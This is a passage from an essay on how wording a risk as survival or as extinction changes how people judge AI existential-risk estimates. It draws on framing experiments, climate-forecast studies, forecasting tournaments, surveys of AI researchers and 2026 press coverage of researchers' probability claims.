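10 percent chance that everyone dies: 0.1 × 8 billion + 0.9 × 0 = 800 million

The possible outcomes are spread very differently. If each of the 8 billion people faced a separate 10 percent risk, the standard deviation of the number of deaths would be

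√(8 billion × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 27,000

and the total would almost certainly be within 100,000 of 800 million. If everyone shares one risk, the standard deviation is 2.4 billion, and the total is either zero or 8 billion. Each individual has the same 10 percent chance of dying in both cases, so the difference matters only to someone who cares what happens to other people.

The frames could sound different when the risk is shared. With a rate, the mortality frame describes deaths that will certainly happen, and the survival frame describes people who will certainly live. With a shared risk, the mortality frame describes something that probably won't happen, which makes it easier to dismiss. The survival frame is also less comforting, because nobody will survive if the catastrophe happens. Both changes would narrow the gap between the frames, although "extinction" may be more frightening than "die",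 which would widen it.

A patient also lives or dies only once, so the contrast is not absolute. The parents in the German trial heard about a single infant's prospects and were more hopeful when the doctor spoke of survival. The effect can therefore appear with a single event, although the doctor's manner also changed in that trial.

### Do people see extinction as a special loss?

How much the spread matters depends on what people think extinction would destroy. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied this by adapting a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which people compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone.

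Most people ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. Schubert and colleagues then asked them whether the difference between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying was greater than the difference between 80 and 100 percent dying. Someone who counts deaths should say yes, because with 8 billion people the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion. Someone who cares most about future generations should say no, because humanity could recover from the loss of 80 percent but not from the loss of everyone. Schubert and colleagues call extinction "uniquely bad" on this view.

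Only a minority took that view without prompting. The table shows how the share changed in other versions of the task, among people who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version of the task | British sample | American sample | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23 percent | 19 percent | 37 percent |
| Catastrophe kills zebras, not people | 44 percent | 35 percent | Not tested |
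| Catastrophe makes people sterile, not dead | 47 percent | 29 percent | Not tested |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50 percent | 39 percent | Not tested |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a near-perfect future | 77 percent | 67 percent | 77 percent |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate death and suffering and neglect the lost future. But among people who had made reducing existential risk their main cause, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad even without a prompt.

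These versions are not strictly frames, because the reminder and the near-perfect future add information. But they suggest that a speaker and an audience can understand "a 10 percent chance of extinction" differently. A speaker who works on AI risk may mean the loss of all future generations, while most listeners think of a very large number of deaths. If listeners think mainly of deaths, the medical findings about the word "die" are more likely to apply to them.

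The survival frame might even have the opposite of its usual effect. "A 90 percent chance that humanity survives" could remind listeners that humanity has a future to lose, and in the experiment a reminder of the future made extinction seem worse by comparison. But that reminder was an explicit passage about recovery and a long future, and the word "survives" alone may not have the same effect.

### From six people to six billion

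Researchers have also changed the number of people at risk in the 600-person disease problem. *A re-examination of the effect of contextual group size on people's attitude* (Shimizu and Udagawa, 2011) brings together several experiments by the psychologist X. T. Wang and others and adds two new ones. In one of Wang's experiments, from 2001, the group at risk was 6 billion people, roughly the world's population at the time. The table shows how many people chose the gamble.

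| Experiment | People at risk | Chose the gamble, "saved" wording | Chose the gamble, "die" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Johnston, 1995 | 6 | 64 percent | 70 percent |
| Wang and Johnston, 1995 | 600 | 40 percent | 68 percent |
| Wang and colleagues, 2001 | 6 | 70 percent | 70 percent |
| Wang and colleagues, 2001 | 6 billion | 36 percent | 66 percent |
| Shimizu and Udagawa, online | 6 | 44 percent | 64 percent |
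| Shimizu and Udagawa, online | 600 | 30 percent | 47 percent |
| Shimizu and Udagawa, online | 60,000 | 26 percent | 43 percent |

When 6 billion lives are at stake, the certain option leaves 2 billion people alive, while the gamble carries a two-thirds chance of extinction. Changing the wording from "saved" to "die" raised the share who accepted the gamble by 30 percentage points. Each group had only 50 people, so the margin of error is about 19 points, but the wording very likely had some effect.

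People chose the gamble at almost the same rate with 6 billion lives at stake as with 600. If they found extinction uniquely bad, they should have avoided the gamble more often with 6 billion. The result fits the finding that most people don't treat extinction as a special loss, but the comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments.

Wang's experiments suggested that the framing effect disappears in small groups, perhaps because people think of six lives as they would think of a family. However, among 1,893 Japanese adults whom Shimizu and Udagawa tested online, the wording shifted choices by 13 to 20 percentage points at all six group sizes, from 6 to 60,000, with no clear trend. In their face-to-face survey, the effect was 14 points for 600 people, 26 for 60 and 11 for 6, though the last narrowly missed statistical significance.

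The participant's relationship to the people at risk may matter more than how many people are at risk. Bloomfield, Sager and colleagues (2006) varied how much participants would care about the group and how much its members depended on one another. They found a framing effect only when the victims were the participant's friends but did not know each other, and that effect was the reverse of the usual one. A catastrophe for all of humanity would kill a listener's friends and family along with billions of strangers, so none of the groups in the study closely matches it.

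The number of lives at stake is therefore a poor reason to expect framing to stop mattering. But these experiments all used risky-choice framing, so they do not show how people would react to simply being told that there is a 10 percent chance of extinction.

### What the patient gets in return

A patient usually considers a dangerous operation because the disease is dangerous too. If a tumor would otherwise kill 60 of every 100 patients, an operation that 90 survive is good news. The mortality frame draws attention to the risk of the operation, and the survival frame to what the patient hopes to gain from it.

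A 90 percent chance of survival may reassure someone about to have major surgery, but it would horrify someone about to board a plane. Most people expect humanity to carry on and don't think of it as a patient who needs an operation, so to them a 10 percent chance of extinction is a risk with no obvious benefit.

Prospect theory gives a reason to expect a smaller framing effect for a shared catastrophe. A person with a deadly disease can easily take death as the reference point, so survival feels like a gain. Someone who had never doubted that humanity would survive may still compare a 90 percent chance of survival with certainty, and so feel a loss in either frame.

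Some people expect large benefits from AI, such as cures for diseases. Their position is closer to the patient's, so the survival frame might reassure them more. An experimenter could test this by describing the benefits of AI to half the participants, then giving everyone the same probability, framed as either survival or mortality.

Patients can also refuse an operation, but a member of the public cannot opt out of a risk that everyone shares. For most listeners, the frame could change an opinion or a vote, but not their exposure to the danger. Experiments in which people choose which treatment they would undergo are therefore a weaker guide to AI than those in which people only rate a treatment.

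### When survival is not a good outcome

The complement of a catastrophe is only that this particular catastrophe doesn't happen. Humanity could avoid extinction and still suffer a disaster that kills billions, or survive without any control over its future. Schubert and colleagues note that existential risks include those that would drastically limit humanity's potential without wiping it out.

Suppose that a forecaster gives the following made-up probabilities for the next century:

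| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 10 percent |
| People survive but permanently lose control of their future | 12 percent |
| A disaster kills 80 percent of people, and humanity recovers | 8 percent |
| None of these | 70 percent |

The forecaster can truthfully say that humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving. A listener who takes this as a 90 percent chance that things turn out well is wrong by 20 percentage points. The listener may also hear a promise of personal safety. In this forecast, a randomly chosen person's chance of dying in one of the two deadly disasters is

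10 + (0.8 × 8) = 16.4 percent

so the chance of living through the century's disasters is 83.6 percent, not 90. When a surgeon tells a patient about a 90 percent chance of survival, the survivor is the patient. When a speaker says that humanity survives, most of the listeners could still be dead.

Medicine has a milder version of this problem, because patients can survive with severe disabilities. The doctor in the German trial dealt with it by giving both the chance that the infant would survive and the chance that a surviving infant would be unimpaired. Each was 50 percent, so the infant had a 25 percent chance of surviving unimpaired.

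The mortality frame leaves out just as much. "A 10 percent chance of extinction" omits the 20 percent chance of the other two disasters in the example, and a listener could take 10 percent to be the total risk. But the survival frame also gives a pleasant name to a set of outcomes that includes terrible ones. "A 90 percent chance that AI does not cause human extinction" is clumsier but doesn't imply that those outcomes are all good.

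### The arithmetic of reducing the risk

The frame also affects how large an improvement looks. Suppose that a safety measure lowers the chance of extinction from p to p − d. Setting other causes of extinction aside, the relative changes are

Cut in the risk of extinction = d ÷ p

Rise in the chance of survival = d ÷ (1 − p)

If the measure lowers the risk from 10 to 5 percent, it halves the chance of extinction but raises the chance of survival by only 5.6 percent, from 90 to 95 percent. An advocate could accurately say that the measure "halves the risk", and a critic that it "improves our chance of survival by about a twentieth". In the medical surveys in Geneva, respondents rated a drug more highly when its results were given as deaths, which suggests that the advocate would persuade more people.

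| Change in the chance of extinction | Cut in the risk | Rise in the chance of survival | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 5 percent | 50 percent | 5.6 percent | 400 million |
| 1 to 0.1 percent | 90 percent | 0.9 percent | 72 million |
| 50 to 45 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent | 400 million |
| 90 to 85 percent | 5.6 percent | 50 percent | 400 million |

As with a patient's risk of death, the mortality frame makes an improvement look bigger only when the risk is below one half. For someone who puts the risk at 90 percent, the same five-point reduction raises the chance of survival by half, from 10 to 15 percent. Because published estimates of p(doom) differ so much, the frame that makes a policy look most valuable depends on which estimate the speaker uses.

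Cutting the risk from 10 to 5 percent avoids more than five times as many expected deaths as cutting it from 1 to 0.1 percent, even though a tenfold reduction sounds much better than a halving. In the survival frame, the tenfold reduction is a barely noticeable rise from 99 to 99.9 percent. Probability weighting could make the tenfold reduction less impressive even in the mortality frame, because people tend to overweight very small risks.

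For a danger that comes only once, the best guide to a measure's value is how many percentage points it takes off the risk. If survival is worth V, cutting the risk from 10 to 5 percent is worth 0.05V in either frame, and cutting it from 1 to 0.1 percent is worth 0.009V.

Ratios are more informative when the danger keeps returning. If humanity faces a 10 percent risk of extinction every century, its chance of lasting ten centuries is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. Halving the risk raises that to 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. This is a 72 percent improvement, although the chance of surviving any single century improves by only 5.6 percent. Halving the risk also doubles the average time until extinction, from 10 centuries to 20, and a tenfold reduction would make it ten times as long. "Halves the risk" is therefore a fair summary, while a single century's chance of survival makes the benefit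 look too small. A speaker should say whether a figure covers one period or the whole future.

### What happens when researchers reword climate forecasts

Of the shared dangers for which researchers have tested different wordings, climate change is the closest to extinction through AI. In both cases, scientists state uncertain risks to large numbers of people, and no single listener can opt out. But most climate forecasts concern degree, such as how far temperatures rise, and people survive in all of them. Only two of the experiments described here clearly compared stating the chance that something will happen with stating the chance that it won't.

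*The future that may (or may not) come* (Morton, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2011) reports two studies, with 88 and 120 participants. Greater uncertainty in a forecast made people less willing to change their own behavior to help the environment when the forecast highlighted possible losses, but more willing when it highlighted the possibility that the losses would not happen. The second study traced this to efficacy, the feeling that one's actions can make a difference.

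If these results hold for AI, the survival frame ("we have a 90 percent chance of avoiding extinction") might motivate people more than the mortality frame ("we have a 10 percent chance of extinction"), because it suggests that disaster is avoidable. But the samples are small for detecting an interaction between uncertainty and framing. The studies are also uncertain evidence about equivalent frames, because a message about possible losses and one about losses that may not happen can be exact complements or differ only in emphasis.

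Spence and Pidgeon also found that describing climate impacts as gains produced more support for reducing climate change than describing them as losses. People who read about gains even judged the impacts to be more severe, but they were less afraid and remembered the information less well, which partly offset the advantage. Gains and losses of this kind are not equivalent in the way a probability and its complement are, so the result is better evidence about persuasion than about the effect of equivalent statements.

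Stating a probability does not by itself seem to damage a scientific message. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) examined 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. Messages that gave an error range or a probability never reduced belief, credibility or willingness to act overall, compared with messages that left it out. Messages about disagreement among scientists never had a positive effect and produced most of the negative effects. This difference matters for AI because experts' estimates of the risk vary so widely that a listener who would accept a single figure of 10 percent as a measured risk may take a list of ten experts' estimates as a sign that nobody knows.

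### "As much as" and "unlikely to be more than"

In *Framing Climate Uncertainty*, Kause, Townsend and Gaissmaier (2019) studied both speakers and listeners. They showed 512 Americans a forecast that winter rain and snow in London would probably increase by about 3 to 33 percent by the 2050s. To explain the forecast to a friend, participants chose between saying that precipitation "could have increased by as much as 32%" and saying that it was "very unlikely to have increased by more than 32%".

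About three-quarters chose "as much as". Democrats and people who thought the consequences would be severe were more likely to choose it, so the choice of sentence gave a little information about the speaker's views.

Another 385 people read one of the two sentences. Those who read "as much as" thought the consequences would be about a third of a standard deviation more severe. But when Kause and colleagues asked how much precipitation would increase, the two groups' average answers were 29 percent and 28 percent, which is not a clear difference.

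Kause and colleagues point out that their sentences are not logically equivalent. Saying that an increase could be as much as 32 percent does not rule out a larger one, and a listener could reasonably find it more worrying. The experiment is a realistic test of how people talk about forecasts, but it is weak evidence that listeners respond to wording alone.

### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

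The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines "unlikely" as a probability of 0 to 33 percent and "likely" as 66 to 100 percent. In *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020) compared negative phrases such as "unlikely" with positive ones such as "a small probability". Both kinds of phrase describe the chance of the same outcome, whereas survival and death are complementary outcomes. The phrases are not strictly equivalent, although people gave them similar numerical values.

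In a computer game, 55 participants read landslide forecasts and decided whether to evacuate the area. They earned 20 points for a necessary evacuation, lost 5 for an unnecessary one and lost 50 for staying when a landslide came. They neither earned nor lost points for staying when no landslide came.

| Outcome | Negative phrases | Positive phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to evacuate before a landslide | 11 percent | 6 percent |
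| Evacuated unnecessarily | 17 percent | 31 percent |
| All wrong decisions | 28 percent | 37 percent |

People made more mistakes with the positive phrases but also scored more points, because they avoided the most expensive mistake. The scoring system made this possible. Evacuating has the better average result whenever the chance p of a landslide satisfies

20p − 5(1 − p) > −50p

which works out to a chance above about 6.7 percent. If the researchers had set a larger penalty for false alarms, the wording that encouraged caution could have produced the lower score. The same disagreement runs through debates on AI, where people who fear extinction think a missed warning would be far worse than a false alarm, while others worry more about the cost of unnecessary restrictions. Evidence that a phrase makes people cautious doesn't settle whether they should be.

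Five years later, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues asked whether these phrases also change what people think of the scientists who use them. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* reports eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 people. In one of them, with 481 British participants, 48 percent thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22 percent when the scientist spoke of "a small possibility".

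The phrases also made people think of different outcomes. When the same participants completed a sentence about how far the sea level was unlikely to rise, 60 percent chose a value that none of the 200 models in a chart had predicted. When the sentence used "a small possibility" instead, 11 percent did. People seem to use "unlikely" for things they don't expect to happen at all, even though they take it to mean a probability of about 24 percent.

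### The two experiments with complements

Two of the eight experiments come much closer to the survival and mortality frames. In one, 497 people read either that the temperature rise was unlikely to be more than 2 °C or that it was likely to be less than 2 °C. They also read either that the sea level was unlikely to rise by less than half a meter or that it was likely to rise by more. The statements in each pair are equivalent under the IPCC's definitions, except when the rise is exactly 2 °C or half a meter.

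People thought more scientists would agree with the "likely" statement for both temperature and sea level, even though "likely" described the milder outcome for temperature and the worse one for sea level. Perceived agreement was therefore higher because the statement said "likely" instead of "unlikely", not because it mentioned the milder outcome. This experiment did not measure how worried people were.

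The other experiment did. Each of 802 people read one of four statements about whether global warming would reach 3 °C.

| Statement | Scientists thought to agree, out of 100 | Said it drew attention to warming reaching 3 °C | Average concern, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to reach 3 °C | 42 | 34 percent | 2.64 |
| Small probability of reaching 3 °C | 59 | 75 percent | 2.66 |
| 10–33% probability of reaching 3 °C | 62 | 79 percent | 2.80 |
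| Likely not to reach 3 °C | 40 | 39 percent | 2.70 |

"Unlikely to reach" and "likely not to reach" are exact complements apart from a slight mismatch in the IPCC's ranges, and people responded to them in almost the same way. The closest comparison to the one for AI is between the numerical statement and "likely not to reach". The first gives a probability for the bad outcome, as "a 10 percent chance of extinction" does, while the second says that the bad outcome will probably be avoided. They differed by 40 percentage points in where people thought they drew attention and by 21 scientists in perceived agreement. The frame may not have caused the whole difference, however, because the two statements are only approximately equivalent and one uses a number while the other uses a word.

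The statements had no detectable effect on concern. Concern differed by 0.10 points on the four-point scale between the numerical statement and "likely not to reach", with a margin of error of about 0.19. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but probably not one larger than about 0.3 of a standard deviation, which is half the difference in optimism among the German parents.

One reason may be that the question was about the consequences of climate change in general. Most people have heard about climate change for years, so one sentence is unlikely to change how worried they are. Fewer people have firm views about AI and extinction, so one sentence could have more effect on that topic. A question specifically about 3 °C of warming might also have produced a larger difference.

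In a further experiment, Juanchich and colleagues asked 873 people how much concern and action the statement was meant to provoke, rather than how concerned they felt. Participants rated "a small probability" clearly higher than "unlikely" on this measure, although the two phrases had produced almost identical levels of concern in the 3 °C experiment. People can apparently notice that a speaker wants to worry them without becoming more worried themselves. If the same is true of AI, saying "a 10 percent chance of extinction" may do more to make the speaker look like a campaigner than to frighten listeners.

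## Does wording change how people hear, or state, the chance of AI catastrophe?

Statements about climate change are only a substitute for statements about AI. In September 2026, statements about AI reached a very large audience. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was quitting the AI industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

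Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI act as people intend, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes Hubinger as writing that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade".

Axios compared this figure with earlier ones from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It gives no time span for those three estimates. The table also includes Coxon's own words about the risk, quoted in Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*.

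| Speaker | Chance | Outcome | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | No number | AI "could kill us all" | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger | More than 10 percent | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Hinton | 10 to 20 percent | AI causes human extinction | Not given |
| Musk | As high as 20 percent | AI catastrophe | Not given |
| Amodei | 25 percent | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given |

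Every number is the chance of a bad outcome, but Amodei and Hubinger are talking about different outcomes, so their numbers don't show that Amodei is more worried. Things could go "really, really badly" while most people live, so Amodei's estimate of the chance that humanity survives could be higher than the remaining 75 percent.

### From the post to the headline

Some news reports changed Hubinger's claim. CBS News kept "more than" in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Maxwell's headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026), dropped it, and the article's summary added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in the sentence Stanciuc quotes. Chen's headline attributed the 10 percent to Coxon, who had given no number, and moved the deadline to 2030.

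The most important change in Chen's headline is the new deadline. If the risk were spread evenly over the decade, a 10 percent chance by September 2036 would mean about a 4 percent chance by the end of 2030. By keeping the 10 percent figure but moving the deadline to the end of 2030, the headline more than doubled the implied risk over the next few years.

The CBS headline "More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'" is ambiguous. It might mean that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of becoming able to kill everyone, which is a weaker claim than a more than 10 percent chance that it does so. According to a BBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and did not explain how AI might cause extinction.

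These changes altered who made the claim, how certain it was and when the danger would come, but none replaced extinction with survival. They can therefore mislead even a reader who is unaffected by framing.

The public reaction can't show how much the wording mattered either. Coxon's post included no probability, and Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). That admission might have alarmed readers whichever frame he had chosen.

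Axios suggests that people inside and outside AI labs hear a "10 percent" chance of catastrophe differently. Inside a lab, the figure can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology. Other people hear a safety warning, as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave the same odds for its next generation of aircraft.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that journalists and the public mistake such figures for expert estimates, although they come from personal judgment and no field has a record of predicting AI extinction. He wants researchers to warn people without giving a number. Gold cites no survey of what the public infers, but his objection is plausible and applies equally to both frames. "A 90 percent chance that AI does not kill everyone" is based on no more data than Hubinger's version, and it may sound more reassuring than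 Hubinger intended.

### Who states the favorable side?

None of the five speakers quoted above gives the chance of survival, but the survival frame occurs in discussions of wider risks. In 2003, the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving the century. He was considering dangers of every kind, not only AI. The words "no better than" made his estimate sound gloomy even though he framed it as a chance of survival. Switching frames would not have given him a bigger number, because a 50 percent chance of survival is also a 50 percent chance of catastrophe.

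A survival frame is not always more comforting than a mortality frame. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, opens by contrasting Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Few people would be reassured to hear Yampolskiy's estimate stated as a 1 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. The survey also found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned, so two groups' estimates may differ because of what they have read rather than how the question was worded.

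Speakers who want to describe a benefit sometimes talk about lives instead. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million:

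0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million

The calculation is right if he means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10 to 9.9 percent. But a reader could take him to mean a thousandth of a 10 percent risk, which would give only 820,000.

"Eight million lives saved" describes the outcome as a gain, like "200 people will be saved" in the 600-person disease problem. But the research would save either everyone or nobody. Though the expected number is a fair way to compare projects, it makes a small reduction in one shared risk sound like saving a predictable number of people.

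People can also give similar numbers with opposite attitudes. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, recalls a podcast interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI and extinction. Asked whether her estimate was therefore zero, she said maybe 15 percent. Hubinger gave "more than 10 percent" as a warning, while Khan apparently considered 15 percent low.

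### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published randomized experiment appears to have compared survival with extinction wording for AI risk, though researchers have measured how people respond to arguments about the risk.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 attendees of an event at Harvard. Over about an hour, Soares gave a short talk on why advanced AI threatens extinction, discussed counterarguments with Kestin, and took questions. The average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. It rose by 12 percentage points among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, while none of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate.

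There was no comparison group, and people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. But if an hour of argument moves an average by about 6 points, changing one sentence may well have a smaller effect, which an experiment would need many participants to detect. Since newcomers moved most, the experimenters should also ask people beforehand how much they know about AI risk.

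A basic version would randomly assign each participant to read one of four statements.

| Group | Statement |
|---|---|
| Mortality frame | "There is a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100." |
| Exact complement | "There is a 90 percent chance that AI does not cause human extinction by 2100." |
| Survival frame | "There is a 90 percent chance that humanity survives AI through 2100." |
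| Dual frame | "There is a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and a 90 percent chance that it does not." |

The main comparison should be between the first two groups, because their statements are exact complements. Both statements contain the word "extinction", so if the association account is right and people react mainly to that word, these two groups should give similar judgments and the survival group should give different ones. If people react mainly to the size of the number, the two 90 percent statements should produce similar judgments.

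Everyone would then rate how worried they are about extinction from AI and say whether they support a specific policy with a stated cost, such as a two-year pause in training the largest models. Later questions could ask what the speaker seems to want, what estimate most experts would give, and how likely things are to turn out well for people in general. The last answer would show whether participants mistake survival for a good future.

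The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5 percent significance level, it is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ d² ≈ 21 ÷ d²

Detecting an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, the size found among the German parents of preterm children, would take only 58 people per group. But the closest climate comparison found a difference in concern of about 0.1 standard deviations, too small for that experiment to distinguish from chance. Detecting a difference that small would take 2,100 people per group, or 8,400 across four groups. Groups of that size could also detect a change of about 5 percentage points in support for a policy that roughly half the public supports.

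A study of that size would be informative even if it found no effect. With 2,100 people per group, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.06 of a standard deviation, so a result near zero would rule out all but a tiny average effect of this wording on worry.

A second experiment could test for information leakage by telling half the participants that a computer had picked the wording at random, which should weaken any effect that comes from leakage. Detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size as that difference, so adding this question to the first experiment would be a mistake.

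### The same people, 600,000 times apart

There is more evidence about how the way people are asked for estimates affects their answers. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, estimated various risks to humanity. It also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 5 percent from any cause and 2 percent from AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

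The institute then went back to the same sample and asked a different question. It first showed people about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | First answer divided by second |
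|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5 percent | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2 percent | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

For a population of 8 billion, a 2 percent risk of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1-in-30-million risk means about 270. A government using the first estimate would treat AI as one of the world's greatest dangers, but one using the second could reasonably ignore the risk of extinction.

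The format and the examples changed together, so their effects can't be separated. People who are asked for a percentage may think mainly of whole numbers and write 1 or 2 when they mean "almost impossible", while "1 in X" makes it easy to write a number in the millions. The examples might have had the same effect by showing how small the chance of a rare event can be. The respondents had also answered the questions before, and some may have taken the second request as a hint that their first answer was too high.

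Karger describes a follow-up in which the institute removed the least likely examples from the list. Several people then chose the lowest probability that remained, apparently to mean "as unlikely as anything you have shown me". The examples must therefore have affected at least some people's answers, but Karger gives no figures for how many, and the follow-up doesn't measure the effect of the format.

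Researchers could easily separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of the examples. They could ask two new groups of people for a percentage and two for "1 in X", and show the examples to one group in each format. The percentage version would give the chance of death by lightning as about 0.0003 percent.

The lower answers are not reliable evidence of what the college graduates believed. Taken literally, the median answer implies that AI-caused extinction is a third as likely as a random baby growing up to be president. Some respondents may have considered that comparison and agreed with it, but others probably just meant that the chance was tiny. Karger is unsure how to interpret these answers, and thinks they should make people more cautious about the experts' similar-looking percentages too.

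As of the 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. Both groups have thought more about these risks and are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them would presumably be smaller, but it could still be large. Even if changing the question affected experts a thousand times less than it affected the public, a 3 percent estimate would fall to 1 in 20,000.

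Both questions asked about extinction, so this isn't survival and mortality framing. It does show that many people don't have a precise probability in mind that they would give in answer to any well-formed question. The survival frame is also awkward for very small odds. A 2 percent chance of extinction is easily restated as a 98 percent chance of avoiding it, but the complement of "1 in 30 million" is "29,999,999 in 30 million", which hardly anyone would say.

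### How far apart do forecasters seem?

The tournament asked participants to make predictions and to persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views during four months of discussion.

The frame affects how large the failure to agree looks. At the start, AI experts gave a 6 percent chance of extinction through AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.5 percent. By the end, the figures were 3 and 0.38 percent. The gap had shrunk from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Stated as chances of avoiding extinction, the final figures were 97 and 99.62 percent, which sound like near agreement.

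A later project brought together 22 people with more extreme views. Those concerned about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25 percent, while the skeptics put it at 0.1 percent, a 250-fold difference. The corresponding chances of avoiding extinction are 75 and 99.9 percent, so the skeptics' figure is only a third higher. Both framings are accurate, but the extinction figures make one side look unreasonable, and the survival figures could hide that the two sides would pay very different amounts to reduce the risk.

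Changing the question narrowed the gap between the groups more than any change of frame could. When the institute asked about the next 1,000 years and included disasters that kill at least half of humanity and greatly reduce wellbeing, the concerned group gave 40 percent and the skeptics 30 percent. A reader who saw only the 250-fold difference would not know that the groups disagreed much more about this century than about the long run.

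The Forecasting Research Institute's newest expert figures also show how much an assumption can matter. They come from a May and June 2026 survey, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years.

| Assumption about AI progress by 2030 | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
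|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| Rapid | 1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |

The median expert's 10 percent in the last cell is the same number as in the headlines about Hubinger, but it refers to a catastrophe that need not kill everyone, covers a period over seven times as long, and assumes that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The figures are also cumulative, like the deaths in the lung cancer problem.

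### What the surveys of AI researchers asked

The best-known estimates from AI researchers come from four surveys that Katja Grace, lead researcher at the research group AI Impacts, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. Grace and her colleagues expected answers to depend on wording, so they often gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a question.

One version asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Kestin and Soares, 1,321 researchers answered it, and their median answer was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. A journalist could accurately report either that the typical researcher sees a 5 percent risk or that researchers on average see a 16 percent risk.

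Another version asked about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control AI, and its median was 10 percent. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so if both groups reasoned consistently, its probability should not be higher than the total. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. However, people tend to give round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5 to 10 percent.

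None of these versions asked for the chance that humanity survives. In the closest question, researchers divided 100 percent among outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". In the 2022 survey, the median for the worst outcome was 5 percent, the same as for the plain question about extinction or disempowerment. Listing good outcomes next to the bad one therefore made no obvious difference. The comparison is loose, because researchers answering this question also had to assume that AI able to outperform people at every task would one day exist.

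That assumption is one reason Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the 2023 questions after reading them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and that almost any result could support an alarming conclusion. He would prefer a careful analysis of each risk. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, objects that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

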